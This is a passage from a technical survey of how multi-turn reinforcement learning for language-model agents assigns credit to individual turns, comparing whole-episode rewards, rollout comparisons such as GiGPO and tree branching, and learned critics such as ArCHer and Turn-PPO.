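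Lu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling LLM Multi-turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management*, showed how to train the summaries with the same final reward. When the transcript passes a set length, their method, SUPO, asks the model for a summary and restarts the context with only the original prompt $x$ and that summary. A rollout with $I$ summaries becomes $I+1$ segments, and the gradient is a sum over them:

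$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Big[R\sum_{i=1}^{I+1}\ \sum_{t\in\text{segment }i}\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big(a_t\mid x,\,c_{i-1},\,\text{turns since }c_{i-1}\big)\Big].$$

Here $c_{i-1}$ is the summary that opens segment $i$ (the first segment has none), and writing the next summary counts as one more action. A summary that preserves the right details makes success more likely, so it gets positive credit more often. Success rates rose by 3.2 points on a synthetic function-calling task and 14.0 points on a difficult search task, with a working context no longer than the baselines'. Neither task is software repair, and the search task has no changing state in the sense used here.

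Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to coding agents in *CompactionRL*. They first showed how much summaries matter by keeping the agent model fixed and changing only the model that wrote the summaries. The success rate on 200 SWE-bench tasks ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%. They then trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, to act and summarize under one final reward. The results below are from tests that all allowed summaries.

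| Training | SWE-bench Verified (200 tasks) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Group comparison, as in SUPO | 61.8% | 21.3% |
| CompactionRL, summaries left out of the loss | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| CompactionRL | 66.4% | 26.2% |
| CompactionRL without averaging over tokens | 60.0% | 21.3% |

Including the summaries in the loss improved results on both tests, which supports the claim that a final reward can teach a model what to write down. The comparison with group credit is less favourable to the view, because CompactionRL, which uses a critic, did better. But the critic's advantage disappeared when Li and colleagues stopped weighting all tokens equally, which suggests that how a method averages its loss can matter as much as how it assigns credit.

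The agent also has to practise with summaries. Li and colleagues trained a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, without them, and its SWE-bench score rose from 47.3% to 52.5%. When they then allowed summaries in the test, the trained model scored 48.2%, below the 50.5% it had scored with summaries before training. *ReSum* (2025) reports the same failure to transfer in search agents.

*RECAP* (2026) objects that the final reward supervises a summary only indirectly, because the summary's effect depends on everything the agent does afterwards, including writing later summaries. It proposes an extra signal for each summary. Li and colleagues considered a separate reward for summary quality but decided against it because a hand-designed measure might miss details the agent will need.

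### What developers report using

Zhipu and Cursor have both described how they train large models, and their recipes for agents differ.

| Model | Update | Unit of credit | Reward | Critic | Size (active parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5, reasoning stage | GRPO, groups of 32 | Whole answer | Pass or fail | No | Not compared here |
| GLM-5.2, agent training | PPO-style, one rollout per task | Token | Final task result | Yes | 750 billion (40 billion) |
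| Composer 2 | Group comparison, no division by standard deviation | Whole rollout, including summaries | Final result plus behaviour and length terms | None reported | 1.04 trillion (32 billion) |

The entries for GLM-5.2 describe SAO and CompactionRL, which Hou, Li and their colleagues say Zhipu used to train the model. The published experiments with these methods used much smaller models. GLM-5's agent training was already asynchronous and used the same two-sided clipping. It drew on more than 10,000 software-engineering environments, as well as terminal and search tasks. Zhipu thus kept the outcome reward for agents but stopped assigning credit equally across an episode.

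Composer 2 is the better example of this view. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, trained it further on code, and then ran reinforcement learning in copies of its own product. Every token in a rollout gets credit from the final reward, even when the rollout spans several summaries. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on Cursor's internal benchmark, up from 36.0% for Kimi K2.5, but an unknown part of that gain came from the extra training on code.

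Cursor's reward does include more than correctness. It has terms for coding style and communication, and penalties for poor tool use, such as creating a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. Cursor added some of them during training after the model picked up bad habits, such as writing long chains of reasoning in code comments or using only the terminal. There is also a penalty for effort,

$$C(x)=\frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)},$$

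where $x$ combines tokens, tool calls and turns, and $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. Each extra unit of effort costs $(1+kx)^{-q}$. With $k=1$ and $q=0.5$, for example, that is 1 at the start and 0.1 by $x=99$, so wasted effort costs more on an easy task than on a long one. These terms shape what the product is like to use. Cursor does not present them as a way to find out which turn fixed the bug.

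They also explain why Cursor doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Suppose all eight rollouts fix the bug, but four score 1.00 and four score 0.99 because of a style penalty. Dividing would give these rollouts advantages of $+1$ and $-1$, the same as in a group where four rollouts fix the bug and four fail.

The Composer 2 results show that whole-episode credit can produce a strong coding agent at large scale. Cursor did not report a run with finer credit, so the results don't show whether finer credit would have helped the agent learn faster or end up better.

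### The echo trap

The best-known evidence against carrying the recipe over unchanged comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on whole-episode rewards, with PPO and with GRPO, in four environments that allowed up to five turns per episode. The models had 3 billion parameters for the shopping task and 0.5 billion for the other three.

| Environment | Task | Turns | Result |
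|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Choose between two options with uncertain payoffs | One | Improves, then collapses |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto targets, where a bad push can be permanent | Several | Improves, then collapses |
| Frozen Lake | Cross slippery ice, where moves can go astray | Several | PPO collapses; GRPO is more stable |
| WebShop | Find and buy a product on a simulated site | Several | Both succeed |

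Early in training on Bandit, the model reasoned in varied ways about what the options' names might imply. Later it repeated nearly the same text every time. Wang and colleagues call this the echo trap. Training reinforces a phrasing that happened to earn reward, the next rollouts contain more of it, and the model stops exploring. Warning signs appear before the average reward collapses. With PPO on Frozen Lake, the spread of rewards within groups fell sharply at step 40, but the average reward did not collapse until step 90, when the gradient also spiked.

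Their remedy, StarPO-S, trains only on the 25% of tasks with the most varied rewards, adds a critic, and loosens both the penalty for drifting from the original model and the cap on how much a token's probability can rise. On Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping 75% of the tasks delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping half prevented it. This filtering helped GRPO less. StarPO-S as a whole delayed collapse and raised success rates, though its Sokoban agent solved only about 21% of puzzles.

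The results of Wang and colleagues fit poorly with their conclusion that methods for single-turn training may not carry over to multi-turn agents. Training collapsed on Bandit, which has one turn and no lasting state, but not on WebShop, the most realistic multi-turn task. The remedies also leave the reward unchanged, so all of them except the critic are repairs to outcome-only training more than evidence against it.

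A stronger objection is that the model's reasoning on Sokoban shrank from 307 tokens per response to 90 over 200 steps, and that some rollouts earned high rewards despite reasoning that did not match the board. Wang and colleagues suspect that a reward for success alone can't separate sound reasoning from lucky trial and error. They call for finer-grained rewards, but tested only a small penalty for bad formatting. Reasoning also shrank on Bandit, from 66 tokens to 18, so long episodes can't be the only cause. And reasoning helped little on Sokoban anyway, since a model trained without it solved 20.7% of puzzles, compared with 21.5% for one trained with it.

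Cursor's results, by contrast, suggest that training did not merely narrow the model to a few familiar solutions. Its average score and its best score over several attempts both rose throughout training, whereas narrowing alone should have left the best score flat. The model did drift towards using only the terminal, which was a similar kind of narrowing, and Cursor corrected this by changing the reward.

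### Reasoning that ignores the question

The same group returned to the problem a year later. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found a form of collapse that the earlier warning signs miss. A model can write varied text for each task while writing much the same mixture for every task. They separate the two with an identity from information theory,

$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X),$$

where $X$ is the input and $Z$ the reasoning. $H(Z\mid X)$ measures how varied the reasoning is for one input, and $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning depends on the input. To estimate the second, they check whether the model's own probabilities can match a piece of reasoning to the prompt it came from. With 64 prompts, reasoning that ignores its input would match 1.56% of the time. Across training runs, one measure of this dependence had a correlation of 0.39 with success, while measures of variety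 had slightly negative ones.

In their explanation, the task's contribution to the gradient is at most proportional to the standard deviation of rewards in a group of rollouts, so it shrinks as the rewards become more similar. Common additions to the loss, such as the penalty for drifting from the original model, do not shrink, so they keep changing the model in ways unrelated to the task. To test this, the researchers sorted tasks by how much their rewards varied and trained a separate model on each quarter. Performance fell steadily from the quarter with the most varied rewards to the quarter with the least.

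This again suggests filtering, now with a cutoff that adapts to each batch. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained with PPO, filtering raised peak success on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9% and on Frozen Lake from 67.0% to 77.9%. It made almost no difference on two mathematics tasks where the model already scored above 92%. With GRPO, filtering raised success on Sokoban from 12.1% to 21.1% but lowered it on Frozen Lake from 70.9% to 67.9%. All of these runs used whole-episode rewards.

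The filter works less well when the result depends largely on luck. When researchers made the ice on Frozen Lake more slippery, the filter still helped at up to 50% randomness, but its benefit had largely gone by 80%. Rewards then vary because of the ice as well as the model's choices, and the filter can't separate these two causes. Live services probably pose the same problem.

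## The view that turns should be credited by comparing rollouts

Whole-episode credit separates useful turns from wasted ones only by averaging over many rollouts. Other researchers want to make this distinction with fewer rollouts. They keep the outcome reward and, like GRPO, train no critic, but they give each turn its own advantage by comparing what happened after different actions taken from the same point. It is difficult to find or create several attempts that start from the same point.

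### Restarting from a point in the text

In mathematics, creating such attempts is easy. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, split a rollout into reasoning steps. At each boundary they give the model the text so far and sample $K$ new endings. The average reward of those endings estimates the state's value, which here is the chance of success from that point. A step's advantage is the change in value across it:

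$$\hat V(s_t)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}R(\eta_k),\qquad \hat A_t=\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t),$$

where $\eta_k$ is the $k$-th ending. If 3 of 9 endings succeed before a step and 7 of 9 succeed after it, the step gets $4/9\approx+0.44$. The extra endings only measure value, and the update does not train on them. The estimate is right on average for any $K$, but it is noisy. With nine endings and a true success rate of 0.5, each value has a standard error of about 0.17.

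Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two mathematics models by sampling nine endings per step. This made each iteration up to twice as slow as PPO for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as slow for the 1.1-billion-parameter one. The larger model still matched PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time, and the smaller one in a third of the time. Most reasoning steps barely changed the chance of success, and equal credit gives those steps as much weight as the few that matter, which helps explain the gain.

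Later methods arrange the endings in a tree. *TreeRL* branches at tokens where the model is uncertain, while *TreeRPO* branches between reasoning steps, according to *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (2025). Branches that share text can share computation, and Yang and colleagues report that this let *TreePO* cut inference compute by up to 43%.

### What it costs to restore a sandbox

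Restarting from the middle of a rollout is easy in mathematics because the text is the whole state. In a coding sandbox, the trainer must also restore the environment. Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that most reinforcement learning environments can return only to their starting state.

Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, explain that a proper restore has to cover both the files and the memory of running processes. If only the files are restored, a running program may still hold contents that no longer exist on disk. In their measurements during a tree search over software repairs, copying the files back, restarting the agent and repeating its earlier commands took 14.2 seconds. Two sandboxes based on virtual machines took about half a second to restore a snapshot and about a second to save one.

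DeltaBox saves only what has changed since the last snapshot. In its developers' measurements, an average step changed about 12% of process memory and 0.005% of the file system. Saving a snapshot took 10.8 milliseconds and restoring one took 1.9 milliseconds. Managing state took up 1–2% of the search's total time, compared with 39–51% with the other systems.

Even when restoring is fast, the model still has to generate the new endings. Scoring every turn of a 60-turn repair with nine endings each would take roughly 16,000 extra turns. Methods for agents therefore either reuse the rollouts they already have or branch at only a few turns.

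### GiGPO: states that recur without branching

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) took the first approach. Rollouts of the same task often pass through the same state, such as one page of search results or one room of a simulated house. The paper's method, GiGPO, uses these shared states in five steps.

1. It samples a group of rollouts from the same starting state and computes the usual GRPO advantage of each, $A^E$.
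2. It collects all the turns, from any rollout, that began in an identical state.
3. It gives each turn a discounted return, $R_t=\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}r_k$. If the only reward is a 1 at the end, the return is $\gamma$ raised to the number of turns remaining, so an earlier success counts for more.
4. It subtracts the mean return of the turns that share a state, and may also divide by their standard deviation. The result is the step advantage, $A^S$.
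5. It trains each turn on $A^E+\omega A^S$, with $\omega=1$ in the experiments.

Suppose four rollouts reach the same page of an online shop, and their returns from there are 0.9, 0.8, 0 and 0. With $\gamma=0.95$, the first return roughly matches success two turns later, and the second roughly matches success four turns later. Subtracting the mean, 0.425, gives the four actions advantages of $+0.475$, $+0.375$, $-0.425$ and $-0.425$. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.426, turns these into $+1.11$, $+0.88$, $-1.00$ and $-1.00$.

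If these four rollouts are the whole group, their episode advantages before scaling are $+0.5$, $+0.5$, $-0.5$ and $-0.5$. The comparison at the page adds little to these except a preference for the faster success. It adds more when the rollouts diverged somewhere other than the page. If all four had succeeded equally fast after reaching the page, every step advantage there would be zero, and the step comparison would credit only earlier turns, such as the one that found the page.

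The credit still depends on everything that happens later in the rollout. If the first and third rollouts clicked the same link, one click would get $+0.475$ and the other $-0.425$. *One Act, Many Masks* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying together the updates of responses that execute the same action. A mistake can also earn credit if the model recovers from it. Feng and colleagues give the example of a rollout that opens the wrong item, goes back to the results page and buys the right one. The wrong click ranks below the right click but above a failed rollout's move to the next page.

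The table gives the average success rates of GiGPO and GRPO over three random seeds on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and on WebShop.

| Model | Task | GRPO | GiGPO, divided by standard deviation | GiGPO, undivided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | ALFWorld | 72.8% | 86.7% | 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | WebShop | 56.8% | 65.0% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | ALFWorld | 77.6% | 90.8% | 90.2% |
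| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | WebShop | 66.1% | 72.8% | 75.2% |

Both methods used groups of eight, and GiGPO needed no extra rollouts. Its bookkeeping added 0.54 seconds to an iteration of about 363 seconds. Success fell when Feng and colleagues removed either the step advantage or the episode advantage, so the local comparison alone was not enough.

These two tasks suit the method because their states recur often. During training on ALFWorld, more than 65% of states came up more than once. Early in training, many of the repeats came from the model returning to states it had already visited. By iteration 140, most groups contained six to eight turns, which Feng and colleagues take to mean that all eight rollouts were behaving alike. But if every rollout takes the same action from a state, the group contains no different actions to compare.

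In software repair, two rollouts that edit the same file will seldom produce identical text. When no state recurs, every step advantage is zero and GiGPO becomes GRPO. Feng and colleagues suggest matching similar states instead of identical ones. That requires a rule for which states count as equivalent, and *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) includes this requirement in its definition of the algorithm. The gains on ALFWorld and WebShop are therefore weak evidence about agents that edit code.

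### States that look alike but have different histories

A model that has just arrived at a product page sees the same page as one that has already rejected three other products, but their next actions may have different chances of success for reasons unrelated to the page. In *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, He, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting bias by computing advantages only from turns that shared both the current state and the recent history the model could see. Compared with these advantages, GiGPO's were noticeably biased, and GRPO's were more biased still.

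Using only such exact matches would remove the bias, but there are too few of them. Nearly every turn in ALFWorld shared its current state with another turn, but only 19% also shared the four states before it, compared with 9% in WebShop. Training on exact matches alone failed when He and colleagues tried it.

Their method, HGPO, compares each turn with all turns in the same state, then with those that also share the previous state, then the previous two, and so on up to $K$ previous states. The final advantage is a weighted average of the results, with more weight on closer matches. With $K=2$ and the default setting, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.

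For the 1.5-billion-parameter model with $K=2$, HGPO raised success from GiGPO's 90.2% to 92.8% on ALFWorld and from 66.5% to 71.5% on WebShop. A simpler change, letting the model itself see four past steps instead of two, helped slightly more, raising plain GiGPO to 93.3% and 73.2%. HGPO still improved on that, reaching 94.9% and 78.1%, but its advantage for the 7-billion-parameter model with four past steps was only 0.3 and 1.5 points.

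Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*, object to a different feature of GiGPO, which is that a turn's credit still comes from the outcome of its own rollout. Early in training on ALFWorld, they found that 22.0% of the steps in failed rollouts made progress towards the goal, while 65.3% of the steps in successful rollouts did not. Their method merges all the rollouts of a task into one graph. Each distinct state is a node, and each action is an arrow to the next state. They then find the shortest known distance $d$ from each state to success and give an action from $s$ to $s'$ the reward

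$$R^G=r_{\text{succ}}\,\omega^{\,d(s')+c},$$

where $r_{\text{succ}}$ is the reward for success, $c$ is the cost of the action and $\omega$, here a discount, is between 0 and 1. Actions leaving the same state compete with one another. Suppose a failed rollout reaches the right product page in one move and then buys the wrong size, while a successful rollout wanders through three other pages first. The direct move gets more credit than the detour, even though it belongs to the failure.

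This works only if the merged states are the same. Otherwise the graph can join the start of one rollout to the end of another and produce an impossible route. Cheng and colleagues prove that actions leading closer to the goal get higher advantages, but the proof assumes a deterministic environment. In a stochastic environment, one lucky transition can make a poor state look close to the goal.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) leaves GiGPO's groups alone and changes how much each turn relies on them. Its method, GACA, measures how improbable the model's response was, relative to the average response in the same rollout. If $c_t$ is that ratio, the advantage is

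$$A_t=(1-\lambda_t)A^E+\lambda_tA^S_t,\qquad \lambda_t=\min(0.5+0.25\,c_t,\;1).$$

The step comparison determines three-quarters of the credit for a response of average surprise, and all of the credit for a response at least twice as surprising as that. The idea is that a surprising response probably came at a point where the model had real alternatives.

On ALFWorld, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, episode credit alone reached 85.9% success and step credit alone 84.6%. The best fixed mixture of the two reached 93.1%, and GACA reached 96.9%. Shuffling the surprise scores among the turns of each rollout cut GACA's success to 88.5%, which suggests that it matters which turns get the extra weight. But the 96.9% comes from the best checkpoint of a single training run, which the researchers evaluated every five updates. Halfway through that run, success was 92.2%. Results can vary widely between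 runs. When Ma and colleagues trained GRPO with three seeds on the same task, the standard deviation of its success rate was 11.1 points.

*Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026; abbreviated CCPO, like an unrelated method in Zhang's survey) compares each turn with every turn from other rollouts that has the same observation, but gives more weight to those with a similar context. The method measures similarity using a frozen language model's internal representation of the recent steps and a few statistics, such as the number of steps so far and the number of distinct pages seen. It adds a second credit for progress, which is the change in estimated value over the next two steps. This lowers the credit of a detour within a successful rollout.

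CCPO reached success rates of 96.9% on ALFWorld and 75.0% on WebShop with the smaller model. Replacing the contextual weights with equal ones lowered these rates by 3.7 and 2.6 points. A less prominent choice, comparing a turn only with turns from other rollouts, made a larger difference. When Han and colleagues also allowed comparisons within a rollout, as GiGPO does, success fell by 6.3 points on ALFWorld and 19.0 on WebShop. This is likely because two visits to a page within one rollout share the same outcome, so comparing them mostly measures which visit came later.

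These methods can't be ranked reliably by their scores. HGPO's best WebShop results allowed 30 steps per episode, while GACA and CCPO allowed 15. Han and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 96.4% on ALFWorld without any training on it, which leaves little room for improvement. With 128 to 140 test tasks, a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks. The comparisons within each paper are more informative. They consistently show that adding some step-level comparison to GRPO helps on these two benchmarks, but they don't show which refinement is best.

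### Branching at chosen turns

A trainer can create shared starting points by branching instead of waiting for states to recur. In *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025) begin with $M$ ordinary rollouts of a task. In each, they pick $N$ turns at random and sample a new ending from each turn. A branch starts halfway through on average, so this gives $M(1+N)$ rollouts with about as much sampling as $M(1+N/2)$ full rollouts would need. With $M=N=2$, that is six rollouts for about the sampling of four.

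Tree-GRPO compares each rollout both with the others in its tree and with all rollouts of the task. The advantages within a tree sum to zero, so the within-tree comparison gives roughly no net credit to turns that every branch shares, and the credit falls on the turns after a split.

On questions that take several searches to answer, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with the tree method scored 36.8, compared with 31.8 when trained with ordinary GRPO on the same budget. Using the tree only to get more rollouts, without the within-tree comparison, gave 33.8, so about two points of the gain came from having more rollouts and three from finer credit. With only the within-tree comparison, training collapsed, because three rollouts per tree are too few for a reliable baseline. The benefit was largest when rollouts were scarce, with the score rising from 14.9 to 31.6 on a budget of two complete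 rollouts per question.

The agents in these experiments used only search tools, so branching required just giving the model the earlier text again, as in mathematics. An agent that changes its environment needs a saved state at every branch point. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (Chai, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes saving such states for agents that operate phone and desktop interfaces. Restoring a state took about 3 seconds, while repeating ten earlier actions took 11 to 16 seconds and could lead to a different state because pages load at different speeds.

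Chai and colleagues choose where to train by asking the model for eight actions at each saved state. They measure disagreement as the chance that two of the eight differ,

$$\hat D=1-\frac{\sum_j n_j(n_j-1)}{N(N-1)},$$

where $N=8$ and $n_j$ is the number of samples that chose action $j$. They keep states where $\hat D$ exceeds 0.45. A five-to-three split scores 0.54 and passes, while a six-to-two split scores 0.43 and does not. Disagreement can reveal uncertainty even when all eight attempts fail, a case in which the rewards alone give no signal. In one of the two test environments, training on these states reached 48.8% on new tasks, against 50.0% for training on every saved state, with about a fifth of the samples.

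The full method first trains single actions at the chosen states, then the ends of episodes from progressively earlier starting points, and finally whole episodes. It used 56–61% fewer environment steps than ordinary GRPO and achieved better results. Some of that reduction may come from a stronger model's help. The saved states come from successful rollouts by Qwen3.8-Max or GPT-6 Astra, and the single-action training rewards the model being trained for agreeing with the stronger model's action.

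Other methods need no expert to choose the branch points. *BPO*, by Chai and colleagues, takes snapshots of a sandbox where the model's next token is most uncertain and samples several endings from each. *TreeHCA* (2026) branches at turns that changed the model's probability of the reference answer. This makes the sample unrepresentative, so *TreeHCA* also derives a correction for this selection.

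### When a comparison identifies an action's effect

All these methods assume that a difference in outcomes reflects the action. Zhang's survey sets out when that is justified. It defines the effect of an action $a$ as

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau^{a})-R(\tau^{a'})\,\big|\,z,\ a'\sim q,\ \rho\big].$$

Here $z$ is the complete state before the action, $a'$ is a reference action drawn from a stated distribution $q$, and $\rho$ is everything that follows: the policy that finishes the episode, the turn limit, the verifier and the source of randomness. The average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of $\Delta$ if the trainer restores the same $z$ before each action, both actions are possible in $z$, and both branches use the same $\rho$.

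For example, a trainer could restore a repair sandbox at turn 12 and sample 40 continuations that start by running the tests and 40 that start by editing a file. If 18 of the first set and 10 of the second succeed, the estimated effect is $+0.20$. Its standard error is about 0.10, so an unbiased comparison can still be noisy. The effect also depends on the policy that finishes the episode, so a careful reorganization of the code may have no measured value if the model can't yet use it.

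Comparing existing rollouts also requires that nothing outside the matched state influence both the choice of action and the outcome. Zhang proves with a small counterexample that, without this condition, even the sign of an action's effect can be impossible to determine.

An agent looks after a server that has a hidden fault half the time, and the text is the same whether or not the fault is present. The agent restarts the server whenever there is a fault and leaves it alone otherwise, and every episode succeeds. Two different worlds would produce these same logs.

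| Fault? | Action in the logs | Reward in the logs | World A: reward for the other action | World B: reward for the other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Leave alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Yes | Restart | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In world A, restarting always works, and leaving a faulty server alone fails. Compared with leaving the server alone, restarting has an effect of 0 on a healthy server and $+1$ on a faulty one, an average of $+1/2$. In world B, leaving the server alone always works, and restarting a healthy one breaks it. The effect is then $-1$ on a healthy server and 0 on a faulty one, an average of $-1/2$. The text, actions and rewards are identical in both worlds, so we can't tell them apart from such data, however much we collect. We could tell them apart by restoring the server and trying the other action.

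The example works only if the agent's choice depends on something missing from the text. A model that sees only the text and samples from its own probabilities can't choose that way. So if a trainer compares turns that the same policy took from exactly the same prompt, the hidden fault can't influence the choice, and the average difference is fair.

GiGPO's groups don't meet that condition, because they match only on the current state, while the model has also read some of the history. That history then biases the comparison in the same way as the hidden fault. HGPO and CCPO reduce this bias by matching more of the history or giving more weight to similar contexts. Logs from people or other agents can be biased in the same way if they knew something that the transcript omits.

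Restoring avoids the matching problem if it covers the whole state. When an agent's entire state is in the text, giving the model the same text again is enough. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) builds on this case. Even then, the software that runs the model can produce slightly different probabilities the second time. Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to see how much their results vary, because a difference between two actions that is smaller than this variation may only be noise.

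## The view that turns should be credited by a model's estimate

Comparison works only where states recur or a trainer can restore them. For other tasks, some researchers train a critic to estimate the final reward from the transcript so far, and they credit each turn with the change in that estimate.

A critic can score a state it has never seen because it has learned from similar ones. In any project, for example, a repair usually ends better if the agent has found the faulty function than if it is still searching. A critic also needs only one rollout per task, so the same number of rollouts can cover more tasks. Its estimate changes as the episode goes on, whereas GRPO compares every turn with the average result from the start of the task, even though by turn 30 a rollout may be almost certain to succeed or already bound to fail. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*,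 Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) identify this fixed baseline and equal credit for every action as GRPO's two main faults on long tasks.

### Temporal differences

Let $V(s_t)$ be the critic's estimate just before turn $t$, where $s_t$ is whatever the critic can see, usually the transcript. The temporal-difference error of the turn is

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

Here $r_t$ is any reward on turn $t$, $\gamma$ is the discount, and $V$ is zero after the episode ends. With an outcome reward, $r_t$ is zero until the last turn, so if $\gamma=1$, the error on every earlier turn is the change in the estimated chance of success. If a designer adds rewards for individual turns, they also enter through $r_t$, as *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) describes.

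Temporal-difference learning trains the critic with the same quantity. Training raises $V(s_t)$ when the error is positive, because the estimate was too low in light of what came next, and lowers it when the error is negative. The critic can learn this way from a single turn, without the rest of the episode.

Take a three-turn repair that fails. In the first turn the agent finds the faulty function, and the estimated chance of success rises from 0.4 to 0.7. In the second it overwrites a file that it needs, and the estimate falls to 0.2. In the third it submits its work, and the tests fail. The errors are

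$$0.7-0.4=+0.3,\qquad 0.2-0.7=-0.5,\qquad 0-0.2=-0.2.$$

Whole-episode credit would penalize the first turn as much as the second. These errors separate them, but only if the critic is right. Generalized advantage estimation lets the trainer choose how far to trust it:

$$A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

The setting $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. The table gives each turn's advantage in the example, with $\gamma=1$.

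| $\lambda$ | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.30 | −0.50 | −0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | −0.60 | −0.20 |
| 0.9 | −0.31 | −0.68 | −0.20 |
| 1 | −0.40 | −0.70 | −0.20 |

At $\lambda=1$ the intermediate estimates cancel, and the advantage is the actual result minus $V(s_t)$. As with any baseline, a bad critic then makes the update noisier but not wrong on average. At $\lambda=0$ the critic's errors bias the update, which is the main objection to critics. Raising $\lambda$ reduces this bias but can penalize a useful turn when the episode fails. In the example, the useful first turn gets positive credit only when $\lambda$ is below 0.5. Above that, other rollouts in which the same turn leads to success have to correct the penalty, just as they do with whole-episode credit.

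### ArCHer: a critic for turns, a policy for tokens

Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, split training into two levels. The upper level treats each whole response as one action. It learns $Q(s,a)$, the expected reward after response $a$, and $V(s)$, the expected reward before the model has chosen a response, by minimizing

$$\big(Q(s,a)-r-\gamma V(s')\big)^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\big(V(s)-Q(s,a_{\text{new}})\big)^2.$$

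The first loss uses turns from a store of past rollouts, where $s'$ is the state that followed. The second also takes $s$ from the store, but $a_{\text{new}}$ is a fresh response from the current policy. Old turns stay useful because they still record how the environment reacted to a given response, while the fresh responses keep $V$ current as the policy changes.

The lower level trains the policy token by token, as in single-turn training, with $Q(s,a)-V(s)$ as the reward for the whole response. It needs no interaction with the environment. Critics like $Q$ and $V$ tend to overestimate returns, so ArCHer trains two copies of each and uses the lower estimate.

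Zhou and colleagues tested ArCHer mainly with GPT-2, a model of about 100 million parameters, on a text detective game, two versions of Twenty Questions, a city-guessing game and WebShop. They compared it with three methods:

- PPO with a critic at every token.
- Imitation of the best 10% of recent rollouts.
- CHAI, which uses a critic to pick the best of five responses from a policy that never changes.

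ArCHer matched the best of these on the detective game and beat all of them on the other four tasks. In Twenty Questions, where each wrong guess or question loses one point, ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000 samples to reach an average score just above −17, while PPO needed more than 100,000. Zhou and colleagues base their claim of a hundredfold gain in sample efficiency on this comparison. PPO also has a critic, so the gain is evidence for reusing old data and scoring whole turns more than for critics in general. The guessing games also have no changing state in the sense used here, since the hidden word or city stays the same.

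In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026), Zhen, Yu and colleagues trained a similar critic on stored turns. With Mistral-7B, their agent solved 97.0% of unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, compared with 76.9% for the best baseline. But the agent already beat the baselines after imitating expert demonstrations in an earlier stage, so the critic may account for little of that lead.

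### Turn-PPO: a whole turn as one action

ArCHer needs new components for storing and reusing data, whereas *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes a smaller change to ordinary PPO. It defines the state as everything up to the environment's latest reply and the action as the model's entire response. The critic gives one estimate per turn, and clipping keeps or drops each response as a whole. This takes the same amount of computation as PPO over tokens.

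They argue that a critic over tokens has to learn two very different kinds of step. Usually the next state adds one token, but at the end of a turn it adds a whole block of output from the environment. Discounting is also a problem over tokens. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 60 turns away keeps 55% of its weight, while a reward 6,000 tokens away keeps almost none, so Li and colleagues had to fix both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ at 1 for the token version. The theory in *ArCHer* also favors a critic over turns. Its worst-case bound on the error in the advantages is $\gamma\sqrt L$ times larger for a token critic than for a turn critic, where $L$ is the maximum length of a response. For 64 tokens and $\gamma=0.95$, that is a factor of 7.6.

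The table shows average rewards, which use different scales for the two tasks. "Crash" means that training collapsed.

| Task | Model | GRPO | PPO over tokens | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, no reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning | Crash | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-3B | Crash | 1.93 | 2.29 |
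| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-7B | Crash | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Scoring by turn made a clear difference on Sokoban and a small one on WebShop. The contrast with GRPO was larger, since GRPO failed in three of the five cases. Li and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by dropping the division by the standard deviation, removing the penalty for drifting from the original model, and putting more tasks in each batch. None of these worked, and they conclude that no variant of GRPO would. That conclusion is too strong, because they did not try the filtering that stabilized training in the RAGEN experiments or the stricter clipping that kept GRPO stable for Hou and colleagues.

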